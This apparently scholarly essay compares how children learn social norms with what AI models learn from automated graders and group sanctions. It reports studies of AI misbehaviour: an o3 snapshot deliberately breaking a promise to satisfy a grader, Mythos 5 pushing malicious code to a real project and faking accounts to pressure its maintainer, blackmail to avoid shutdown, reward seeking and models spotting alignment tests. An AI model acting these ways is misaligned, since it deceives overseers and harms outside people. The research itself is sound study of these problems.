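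Familiarity alone can't explain the 2011 results, because all the children had seen the adult's action equally often but protested about twice as much when he seemed to know the objects. Heyes can attribute this difference to past rewards for copying confident adults. To test this, she suggests rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does and then bringing in the puppet. If her explanation is correct, they should protest when the puppet copies the adult. If they have inferred a norm, the rewards should have little effect.

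Until researchers settle this, the learning claim can still be defended. On Heyes's account, a child who protests about an action she has seen once is drawing on long experience of other people's smiles and frowns. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (2024) describes approval and disapproval as an integral part of infants' experience, so this history starts early. The experiments can show that a child can learn a norm about pushing a block across a board without being corrected on that action, but they can't show that she could have learned it if nobody had ever corrected her about anything.

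Heyes thinks that children later learn to think explicitly about what is allowed or required, mainly by talking with other people. For example, six-year-olds usually can't find the moral of a story, but they can when they explain the story to an adult. Moral reasoning also developed further in 10- to 15-year-olds whose parents and friends asked for their opinions and checked that they had understood them. This second finding is only a correlation, and children who reason well may prompt such conversations. But if Heyes is right about the cause, children benefit from something closer to Brandom's practice of giving and asking for reasons than to reward and punishment.

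Brinck objects for a different reason. She accepts that three-year-olds understand the rules of daxing but denies that these are social norms, because they only determine what counts as daxing, just as a country's requirements determine who counts as a schoolteacher. A teacher whose diploma turns out to be forged loses that status, while a qualified teacher who always arrives late is still a teacher but violates a norm for how teachers should behave. According to Brinck, the puppet is failing to dax, not daxing badly. The children therefore explain the game to it ("I'll show you, this is how you dax!") and don't blame it.

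The distinction is useful, but the rules of daxing are still norms in the broad sense, because the puppet said it would dax and failed. Brinck's objection is also weaker against the 2011 experiment, in which nobody named a game and Max said only "Now I have that." Three-year-olds also protest when someone steals or destroys another person's property, which is clearly a matter for blame. But their families have probably corrected them about other people's toys many times, so these protests are little evidence of whether they needed correction. Researchers use arbitrary games because the children can't have met the rules before.

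### Rules among children

Brinck also thinks laboratory games make children look stricter about rules than they are. In ordinary play, two- and three-year-olds negotiate who is the doctor and what the stick stands for, and change both as they go. In one study of after-school care, children as old as nine changed the rules of games to help weaker players. When an adult joined in, they tended to ask the adult about the rules instead.

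*Children's Norm Enforcement in Their Interactions With Peers* (Köymen, Lieven and colleagues, 2014) examines what happens when the adult leaves the room. In the first experiment, 48 pairs of friends aged three or five sorted objects by colour or shape. An experimenter taught the children separately. In some pairs, one child learned only the colour rule and the other only the shape rule, and neither knew the other had learned a different rule. In the other pairs, both children learned both rules.

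Children at both ages told each other what was correct more often when they had learned conflicting rules. But three-year-olds did this more than five-year-olds when both children knew both rules and could have used either. In about a tenth of the sessions in this first experiment, the children never agreed on a rule, or each carried on with their own. A second experiment, with 48 pairs aged five or seven and harder versions of the games, found no difference between the ages.

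The three-year-olds usually phrased their objections as facts about the objects, such as "the red marble goes in here". Such sentences made up 80 per cent of their normative protests, compared with 66 per cent for the five-year-olds. The children may have been echoing the experimenter, who had said things like "all the green ones go here". But in the second experiment the experimenter said "must go", and the children didn't use "must" any more often than in the first.

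The experimenter reminded children of the rule if they made mistakes while learning it, so this study doesn't test whether they could have learned it without correction. It does show that a child may learn nothing from a peer's correction. If a girl who sorts by colour puts a yellow bird with the yellow hedgehogs, and her friend tells her that it goes with the birds, she may insist that he is wrong. They then have to settle which rule to use without an adult's help.

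Children can also create norms for themselves. Göckeritz and colleagues (2014), whose work Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, gave five-year-olds an apparatus that they had to operate together to get rewards. The children worked out rules for who did what. When newcomers arrived who didn't know the rules, the children said things like "One should do it this way!" instead of negotiating again, as if they had discovered the rules rather than made them up.

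A norm can therefore begin without an adult to teach or enforce it, but these children still had one another. In *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) asked whether children need even each other. They had 128 five-year-olds invent a way to play with a toy while puppets were present. Some children invented the game with the puppets and others invented it alone, and some of those who invented it alone also played it alone. When a new puppet then used the toy the "wrong" way, the five-year-olds protested at similar rates whether they had invented and played the game with others or alone. A further 64 three-year-olds also enforced rules they had created, but less often.

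This is surprising, because in another experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, three-year-olds enforced a new rule only if everyone present had agreed to it. Even a 90 per cent majority wasn't enough. Perhaps open disagreement stops a child from treating something as a rule, but a lack of input from others doesn't.

The solo players are the closest these experiments come to children who make norms without a community. Their protests show that they hold others to their rules, but don't show whether they hold themselves to them. Hobbes's objection, that someone bound only to herself can release herself, applies to a child who changes her own game halfway through. To answer it, researchers would need to see whether she treats the change as a mistake or as a new way to play.

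### How we do things around here

Building on Ginsborg's idea that a response can seem appropriate without a rule, Kristin Andrews argues in *Naïve normativity* that infants acquire a sense of "how we do things around here" before they can talk or state rules. To have this sense, an infant must be able to tell who belongs to her group and which behaviour is proper in it. Andrews compares infants to the goslings that followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz because he was the first creature they saw after hatching.

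The goslings are a weak example, because attachment to Lorenz would explain why they followed him and became upset without him, even if they had no sense that they ought to be there. Studies of children are better evidence that norms are tied to groups. Rakoczy and Schmidt report that three-year-olds criticised members of their own group more than outsiders for playing a game wrongly, but objected equally to both for harming someone. The influence of a particular community may also grow with age. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026), children's sharing begins to differ more between societies at around 7 to 10 years.

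If Andrews is right, a child needs a community to learn from, but its members don't have to hold her to account. Correction may still start very early. When a reader asked whether naïve normativity is innate, Andrews suggested that infants might learn it at the breast. When a baby stops sucking, her mother jiggles her, which is at least a simple form of correction, and the baby learns that she should carry on.

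### Deaf children who invent their own signs

Most deaf children have hearing parents. If they can't learn the speech around them and nobody uses a sign language with them, they have no shared language to learn, and they communicate in gestures that researchers call home signs. In 1998, Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander reported on such children in American and Chinese families. Their mothers gestured while talking, but the children combined gestures into sentences with a regular order. A child might gesture the thing acted on before the action, for example, as if to say "cheese eat". The American and Chinese children developed similar patterns, though they had never met.

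Relatives responded to what the children wanted, which gave the children a reason to keep signing. But Goldin-Meadow and Mylander looked for evidence that mothers had shaped the order of the gestures by approving of some sequences more than others, and found none. Emily Carrigan and Marie Coppola (2017) tested how well mothers in Nicaragua understood the home signs of their adult deaf children. The mothers did worse than deaf users of American Sign Language who had never met the signers. The structure of the signs is therefore unlikely to have come from what the mothers could follow.

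These children developed a regular system without a model for it and apparently without correction of its form. But a regular order isn't yet a norm. A child who always signs "cheese eat" is treating that order as a standard if she corrects her brother when he signs "eat cheese", or repairs the same slip in her own signing. Even then, she would have grown up with people who scolded her for grabbing food and made her wait her turn, so she could have learned from them that there are right and wrong ways to do things.

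## What does an AI model learn from an automated grader?

Children in experiments on norms have already spent years among people who correct them. Similarly, before any grader scores a language model, the model has learned to continue enormous amounts of text in which people praise, blame and argue with one another. It can usually explain what is wrong with tangled code before it gets a score for writing any. Experiments on models therefore can't show what can be learned from scores alone. But researchers can copy a model and give each copy a different belief about its grader, which helps them find out what the scores added to what the model had already learned.

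### Four graders

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write maintainable code, and asks it to add discounts to an online shop. The simplest grader runs tests, such as checking that a 10 per cent discount on a £50 order leaves £45 to pay. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't, or it scores the share of tests it passes. The standard came from the programmer who decided the right totals, and it covers only what she thought to test.

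Another grader, called a reward model, learns from human comparisons. People look at two attempts at the same task and pick the better one. The reward model then learns to give each attempt a number, its reward, that predicts these choices. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer attempt A to attempt B is

1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

where e is about 2.718. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 means a 73% preference for A, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. The standard comes from the people who made the choices and from whoever told them what to look for, but their reasons are lost. If one person chose an attempt for its clear names and another chose it for its length, the reward model learns from two votes for the same attempt.

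A language model can also grade with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. For the discount task, it might give up to 0.4 for keeping each function to one job, 0.3 for names a newcomer would understand and 0.3 for leaving unrelated code alone. Dong and colleagues used a grading model with criteria like these to rank code that had passed its tests. Someone has to write the rubric, but the grading model decides which names a newcomer would understand. It learned what the rubric's words mean from text people wrote. A second rubric for applying the first would only postpone that decision, as a definition of "food" did for the librarian with the cough sweet.

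The remaining grader is a language model that judges how well an output fits a written statement of principles. A rubric for the discount task would be useless for a question about a friend's illness, but a principle of honesty applies to both. Anthropic calls its statement for its Claude models a constitution. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss this 20,000-word description of Claude's values and character, which Anthropic uses to train Claude both on example texts and by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's staff wrote the principles, and the grading model has to interpret them in cases the staff never considered.

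Each of these graders applies a standard that people supplied. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) tried training without one. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave itself a reward from 0 to 9 after each answer, without being given any criteria. Zhong trained it 60 times from the same starting point, and the results all differed. Some versions claimed to have feelings as people do, one became a Party loyalist, and another produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words. One learned to say in its answers that they were well structured and deserved 10 out of 10. Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project, and a model this small may drift more easily than a large one. Still, the model's situation resembles that of Kripke's person considered in isolation, for whom whatever seems right is right.

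### One update

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the discount task, and the grader scores them 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the training program compares each score with the others in its group. The mean is 0.6. The squared differences from the mean are 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.1, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.316. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by 0.316 gives the push that attempt gets.

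| Attempt | Score | Score minus mean | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.4 | +1.26 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.63 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.63 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.26 |

The program then adjusts the agent to make it more likely to write text like A and B and less likely to write text like C and D. The adjustment toward A is twice as large as the adjustment toward B.

Only the grader's scores reach the agent. The grader may have written a page about why D is hard to maintain, but the update would be the same if it had written nothing or had based the same scores on brevity. The junior programmer's colleague, by contrast, told her that her function did two jobs. The agent can learn from an error message while working on the task, as a programmer learns from a crash, but the message comes from the program it is writing, not from the grader.

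The push each attempt gets also depends only on how its score compares with the rest of its group. If the grader had given 0.10, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, the pushes would have been the same, so the least tangled of four terrible attempts gets as strong a push as an excellent one. If all four attempts got the same score, none would get a push, and the agent would learn nothing from the comparison.

### Traits that come along with the score

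The push applies to everything in an attempt, including features that the grader ignored. Suppose A and B put text in double quotation marks, while C and D use single ones. The choice doesn't change what the code does in Python, and the rubric doesn't mention it. But A and B got an average push of about +0.95, so the agent becomes more likely to use double marks. If A and D had been the two attempts with double marks, their pushes would have cancelled out.

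*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average value of a trait. The change depends on how closely the trait correlates with success. In a simulation of a very simple learner, a trait that had no effect on the reward became more common when it happened to accompany high-quality actions and less common when it accompanied poor ones. A trait absent from all the learner's possible actions couldn't change. Similarly, the machine that sorts marbles by size lets only red marbles through when all the small ones happen to be red.

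Over many tasks, features that happen to accompany high scores, such as quotation marks, should matter less, because they will sometimes accompany low scores too. A habit that raises scores on every task has an advantage. Writing short functions might help with one kind of task, but working out what the grader rewards and doing that could help with nearly all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion using a toy model, in which reward-seeking became dominant when training was varied enough, even if it was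 very rare at the start.

But reward can shape a learner that never aims at it, as Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, so if training has never strengthened a model's thoughts about reward, it gives the model no reason to start acting for the sake of reward. Natural selection similarly shaped the dances of Sellars's bees, although no bee aims at what selection favored.

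Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, which people often confuse. A model hacks its reward if it gets high scores by doing something its designers didn't intend, and it seeks reward if it reasons about what will score well and acts on that reasoning. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game by spinning in circles was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model that writes good code and scores well, having decided not to cheat on its tests because a grader would probably catch it, is seeking reward without hacking it.

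### How to tell a norm from a grader's verdicts

A learner may pick up a habit that happened to score well in training, rather than the norm or the grader's verdicts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right. During training the coin had always been at the right-hand end, so both habits scored equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such mistakes on a larger scale, using over 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar environments. Features that stood out strongly influenced which goals the agents pursued in those environments.

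A coding agent could have learned to write maintainable code, to write whatever its grader rewards, or just to write short functions. If the grader rewards maintainable code and short functions are usually maintainable, researchers can't tell from ordinary tasks which of these the agent learned. They have to find or create situations in which these standards conflict.

| What the agent has learned | If it believes the grader now rewards tangled code | If a short function would be harder to follow |
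|---|---|---|
| To write maintainable code | Still writes maintainable code | Writes a longer function |
| To write what the grader rewards | Writes tangled code | Writes whichever it expects to score better |
| To write short functions | Still writes short functions | Writes the short function anyway |

Real models may combine these standards, and, as with quaddition, more complicated standards will always fit the results. But evidence against one rival standard is useful even if others remain.

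### Changing what a model believes about its grader

More scores from a grader can't rule out that the model has learned the standard "write whatever this grader scores highly". Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI addressed this by keeping the scores the same and changing what the model believed about the grader. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and blog posts about what various people and programs prefer. "Believed" here means only that, after this training, the model answers questions and acts as if the documents were true.

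In one experiment, the documents for one copy of the model said that OpenAI's grader rewards a compact way of building lists and that users prefer explicit loops. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. If each copy wrote the code its documents said the grader rewards, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The researchers included users' preferences because a model told only that the grader rewards loops might conclude that users prefer them too, and write loops to help the users.

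The researchers first checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method always correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. It was less reliable for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks when the users and the grader conflicted. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the result is a reason not to read too much into small differences.

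The researchers then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed much less across snapshots when these other authorities conflicted with each other. The rise in siding with the grader was large and steady on some sets of tasks, but the evidence was mixed on others.

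The researchers also tested the method on a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found it couldn't complete its coding task without it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Others had learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each group broke the promise.

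| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that had learned the norm of keeping promises would keep them whether or not the grader favoured keeping them. The late snapshot mostly didn't, so its behaviour was much closer to following the grader's verdicts. In one of the runs that the researchers chose to publish, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the tests had to pass, and planned to make the promise and break it. Its reasoning included the words "This is explicit deception", so it could evidently recognise that the norm applied.

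The right side of the table shows that the late snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. Anyone who saw only those runs would think it had learned to be honest. The early snapshot broke its promise more often in that condition, but its behaviour depended less on the grader.

The rise might instead have occurred because later snapshots absorb documents better, or because they think for longer and so are more likely to remember what the documents said. Højmark and colleagues examined both explanations and concluded that neither accounted for the rise. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little, which supports their conclusion, because better memory should have affected those too. Some difference between the documents could still have favoured the grader.

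The effect doesn't always appear. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment for a course project and didn't find it in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also found large differences between models that others had trained to cheat on tests. This training increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Training on scores can therefore produce a learner that follows the grader's verdicts, but it doesn't always do so, and nobody has yet established which differences between models or training runs are responsible.

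### Keeping to the letter of a norm

The grader can also apply a norm correctly and still teach the wrong thing. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies what happens when a norm has exceptions. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people got a dog because dog owners were allowed out for walks. They broke no rule but defeated the purpose of the lockdown, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance.

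In one of Alcaraz's examples, an agent plays a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which it must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. Eating ghosts also earns points, so the agent has an incentive to walk up to orange ghosts and eat them. A grader that only counts violations will find none. The agent has learned to do what the rule permits, but it hasn't fully learned the norm behind the rule, which is to eat ghosts only as a last resort.

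This differs from reward hacking, in which the grader rewards the wrong thing. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) compares that problem to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Midas gave a bad description of what he wanted. The rule for vegan Pac-Man may accurately describe when eating a ghost is permissible, but it doesn't cover bringing about the exception on purpose.

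Alcaraz proposes replacing the single score with several in a strict order. The agent first minimises outright violations. Among the remaining options, it minimises failures to comply with norms that it has put out of force, and it pursues the reward for its task last. An agent is responsible for putting a norm out of force if it could have acted in a way that made this less likely. For example, it is responsible if it walks up to an orange ghost, but not if one corners it.

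This ordering is still not enough for a self-driving car that may use the pavement only if the road is blocked. The car didn't put the obstacle there, so the ordering lets it drive on the pavement even if it could take a longer route by road. Alcaraz adds a score for reaching the destination and another for complying with the norm whether or not an exception applies, and ranks both above the ordinary reward. The car should take the detour if there is one and use the pavement if there isn't.

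The improved agent behaves more as the norm's authors would want, but mostly because Alcaraz worked out what the norm was for and built that into the scores. Testing the agent on a new kind of loophole would show whether it had learned anything about that purpose. If it needed another score for each loophole, it would only be adapting to a better grader. People also close loopholes one at a time, but someone who got a dog to get around lockdown rules usually knows he is using a loophole, and would understand a neighbour who pointed it out.

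Alcaraz thinks norm avoidance should be easier to prevent in artificial agents than in people, because artificial agents can't have insincere intentions. That claim is reasonable for the small simulated agents in the thesis but hard to defend for language models, since a snapshot of o3 made a promise while planning to break it.

### Training on reasons

Some recent training gives models the reasons that scores leave out. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on texts and then counted how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. AI models had sometimes behaved badly in such dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

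According to *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training a model on good responses lowered the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%. The model saw the same good behaviour in both cases, so the deliberation must have contributed to the further drop. In another set of texts, an assistant advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, a situation unlike the test. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the test.

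These models had evidently learned more than the surface of their training texts, because advising a person is very different from being in a position to blackmail someone. But Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on scenarios like those in the test improved the score on that test and not the results of separate audits of the model's behaviour.

But the models in these comparisons learned from written examples, not from a grader's scores, so the findings support Sellars and Brandom more than automated grading. Unlike a score, a response that comes with its reasons connects "blackmail" to other words and to what one should do next. The models still didn't take part in giving and asking for reasons, since they couldn't question the texts. The results also don't show whether the models learned to treat blackmail as wrong or to produce the sort of response that Anthropic approves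 of. Changing the models' beliefs about what Anthropic's graders reward, much as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would help to show which they learned.

The documents a model was trained on earlier can also change what it learns from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a Model Spec, a developer's statement of how its model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on documents about different statements could learn different values from identical examples. Much as in Kripke's puzzle, the examples fitted more than one standard, and the earlier documents helped determine which one the model learned. This method gives developers some influence over what a model does in new cases, though it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic.

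It is uncertain how far that influence extends. For example, a model may have learned to act well in conversations about ethics but not in the middle of a long technical task.

### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of this kind after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm.

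Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If that had been an honest mistake, the model might have known the norm against harming strangers and been wrong only about the facts. In work for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

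After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

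Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to this question, it cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models did. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, since random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

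By Sellars's standards, the model had only part of the norm. It could infer from a description of the attack that "this would harm a real person", and then that "this is out of scope", but these conclusions didn't lead it to stop. A person who reads her sister's diary knowing she shouldn't has the same gap. But she may feel guilty, hide what she did or resolve not to do it again, all of which show that she treats the norm as one she has broken. Of the runs in which the models attacked, between 11% and 57%, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The rest showed no sign of the norm, even though the models could state it when asked.

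Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish their tasks, whether or not the evidence supported those conclusions. That would fit the late snapshot of o3, which broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. It would also explain why the same model could answer direct questions well, if graders had scored those answers separately. But the researchers had no access to details of the training, so this is a hypothesis. Comparing snapshots of Mythos 5 from different stages of training is one way to test it.

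To find out how widespread the behaviour was, they also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and its GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is harder to interpret because it usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. When Opus 5, another Anthropic model, did not attack, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. When Mythos 5 did not attack, it had mostly given up because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an email account, so in those runs it conformed to the norm only because it had failed to break it.

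Anthropic's later models did much better, with Mythos 5.1 trying to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they were much more likely to reason that the exercise might be a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The later models may have learned either not to attack strangers or to recognise when someone is checking whether they do. To find out which, researchers would need exercises that these models can't recognise as tests, or a way to change what the models believe about who is checking.

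## Do AI agents learn norms that a group enforces?

People often learn a group's norms because the group shuts out anyone who breaks them. If a new employee takes the wrong tone in meetings, her colleagues may stop asking for her opinion without telling her why. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to work out which norms a group enforces and to follow them. Newcomers need this ability because a group's norms may be arbitrary, change quickly and differ from those of neighboring groups.

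### A newcomer to a discussion

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-wrote, tested this ability in language models. Three agents discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. Two, both running OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, were established members who knew a rule about how messages had to look. The newcomer, running Google's small Gemma-3 4B, didn't know the rule. If its message followed the rule, it received the members' latest answers and reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise, it received only "No response."

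The researchers used 48 rules, such as including a lightning emoji, using the word "true" exactly twice, or writing "drendal" instead of "and". They chose arbitrary rules so that the models couldn't already know them from training. Each run had 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion on each. At first the newcomer mostly watched the members talk, and later it mostly took part.

The newcomer rarely followed the rule when it had only a record of its last ten discussions, and it got fewer than 30% of the questions right. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also mostly failed to follow the rules with this memory alone. The newcomer did better when a second model edited its drafts before it sent them. Wynn and colleagues call this editor a normative module and tried four versions of it.

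| Module | How it edits a draft |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Makes the draft consistent with patterns in the members' messages, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down a rule based on the members' messages, then applies it |
| Contrastive | Compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that they refused to answer, writes down a rule and applies it |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the rule is and how strongly that member enforces it, then settles on a rule and applies it |

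Direct Edit did best, keeping the rule 61% of the time on average, although it never states the rule. Modules running Gemma 4 31B kept the rule 69% of the time, compared with about 35% for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5-nano. Rules that required inserting a symbol or a fixed word were fairly easy to follow, but when a rule required using a word an exact number of times, modules did so in only 17% of cases.

Some of the failures would be odd if the system had learned a rule. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the group required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when the group required that instead. Differences in what the newcomer happened to see may explain part of this gap, but a person who had worked out one of these rules would probably have no trouble with the other.

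### Rules and quirks

Members of real groups also do things that nobody requires. In a further experiment, members had quirks that did not affect whether anyone answered the newcomer. For example, the group might enforce a lightning emoji while individual members also used a star, the word "side" or the invented word "velmish". One Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning emoji but wrote a rule requiring all four. It also gave them separate uses, such as marking secondary points in lists with stars.

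Systems that followed the norm better generally copied more quirks, and many systems copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. Modules that took account of refusals copied somewhat fewer quirks.

The newcomer faces a practical version of the quaddition problem. If it sends a lightning emoji and a star and gets an answer, the answer fits two rules, "include lightning" and "include lightning and a star". It could notice that only one member uses stars, or it could leave the star out and see whether it still gets an answer, which a newcomer that copies everything never does.

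Wynn and colleagues then gave copying a downside. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, which would take up about half the limit. The newcomer and its module were both told about the limit. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest module model, accuracy and norm-following each fell by over 50%, whichever module it was running. Children in Keupp's experiment, however, copied a useless step less often when copying had a downside. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate behaviour without distinguishing the parts that the group enforces.

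The modules' instructions and inputs may explain some of the failure. Direct Edit was instructed to write a message consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts, which included the quirks. The Theory of Mind module received the members' messages without labels showing who had sent them, which made it harder to see that a habit belonged to only one member. The Contrastive module was instructed to edit in plain text with no special characters, though many of the norms required a symbol or an emoji. Wynn and colleagues think the problem goes beyond prompting and scale, but better instructions and stronger models could still improve the modules a lot.

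The experiment also used only one set of questions and one newcomer at a time, in a group whose norm was already settled. No people attempted the task, so the comparison with children relies on a very different experiment. Most importantly, the refusals never changed the model itself, so the newcomer could learn only from the text in front of it. The results therefore don't show what a model would learn if its training depended on a group's sanctions.

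### Learning from punishment

Earlier experiments did train agents on sanctions, but these agents were small neural networks that moved around simple game worlds and knew no language. The research began with the question of why human groups enforce rules that seem to have no practical point, such as what colour to wear to a funeral. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), another paper that Hadfield co-wrote, calls these "silly rules" and argues that they can make a group more robust. Important rules may come up rarely, so members get few chances to see whether the group still enforces them. Silly rules provide more chances, with little downside if breaking or enforcing them does little harm.

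Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, tested whether silly rules also help agents learn. Eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colours, earning 4 points for each. One colour was poisonous. An agent that ate a poisonous berry kept earning 4 points per berry for 100 steps, then only 1 point. Because of the delay, agents with no rule against the poisonous berry never learned to avoid it.

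In other groups, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour to the other agents. Any agent could fire a beam that took 20 points from the agent firing it and 35 from its target. If the target had changed colour, the agent that fired also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Agents in these groups first learned not to fire at innocent targets, then to hit offenders, and finally to avoid the poisonous berry.

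A third set of groups also had a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents in these groups broke the rules more often at first, since there were two forbidden berries, but later they ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with one taboo. They were also less likely to go back to punishing the innocent. This is probably because they got more practice at punishing and being punished. But the extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, partly because every punishment for eating a harmless berry reduced the group's reward without preventing harm.

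The program, not the agents, decided which berries were forbidden, marked the offenders and rewarded whoever punished them. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules and private individuals enforced them. The experiment also doesn't depend on the agents understanding what a rule is. They learned to conform much as a cow learns to keep away from an electric fence, though their punishment came from other agents that were also learning.

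In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the content of the norms emerge from the agents' own behaviour. Every agent could see every punishment in the group, and learned from these to predict whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. The researchers also gave the agents a motivation to punish whatever the group punished. If a few agents happened to punish the same thing early on, others joined in, and the chance pattern could become a norm.

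In two games where agents could benefit from other agents' work without contributing, these norms reduced freeloading and helped the agents settle on the same way of cooperating. The norm that took hold wasn't always the best one. People could also take part in a system like this. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could learn local driving customs from a shared record of when drivers honk at each other.

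These results support a weak version of the learning claim, since some of the agents learned from sanctions what they couldn't learn alone. But the berry was poisonous regardless of what the community did, and the poison was hard to learn about because its effects came late. A program that deducted points as soon as an agent ate the wrong berry could probably have taught the agents to avoid it too.

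### Norms as patterns of approval

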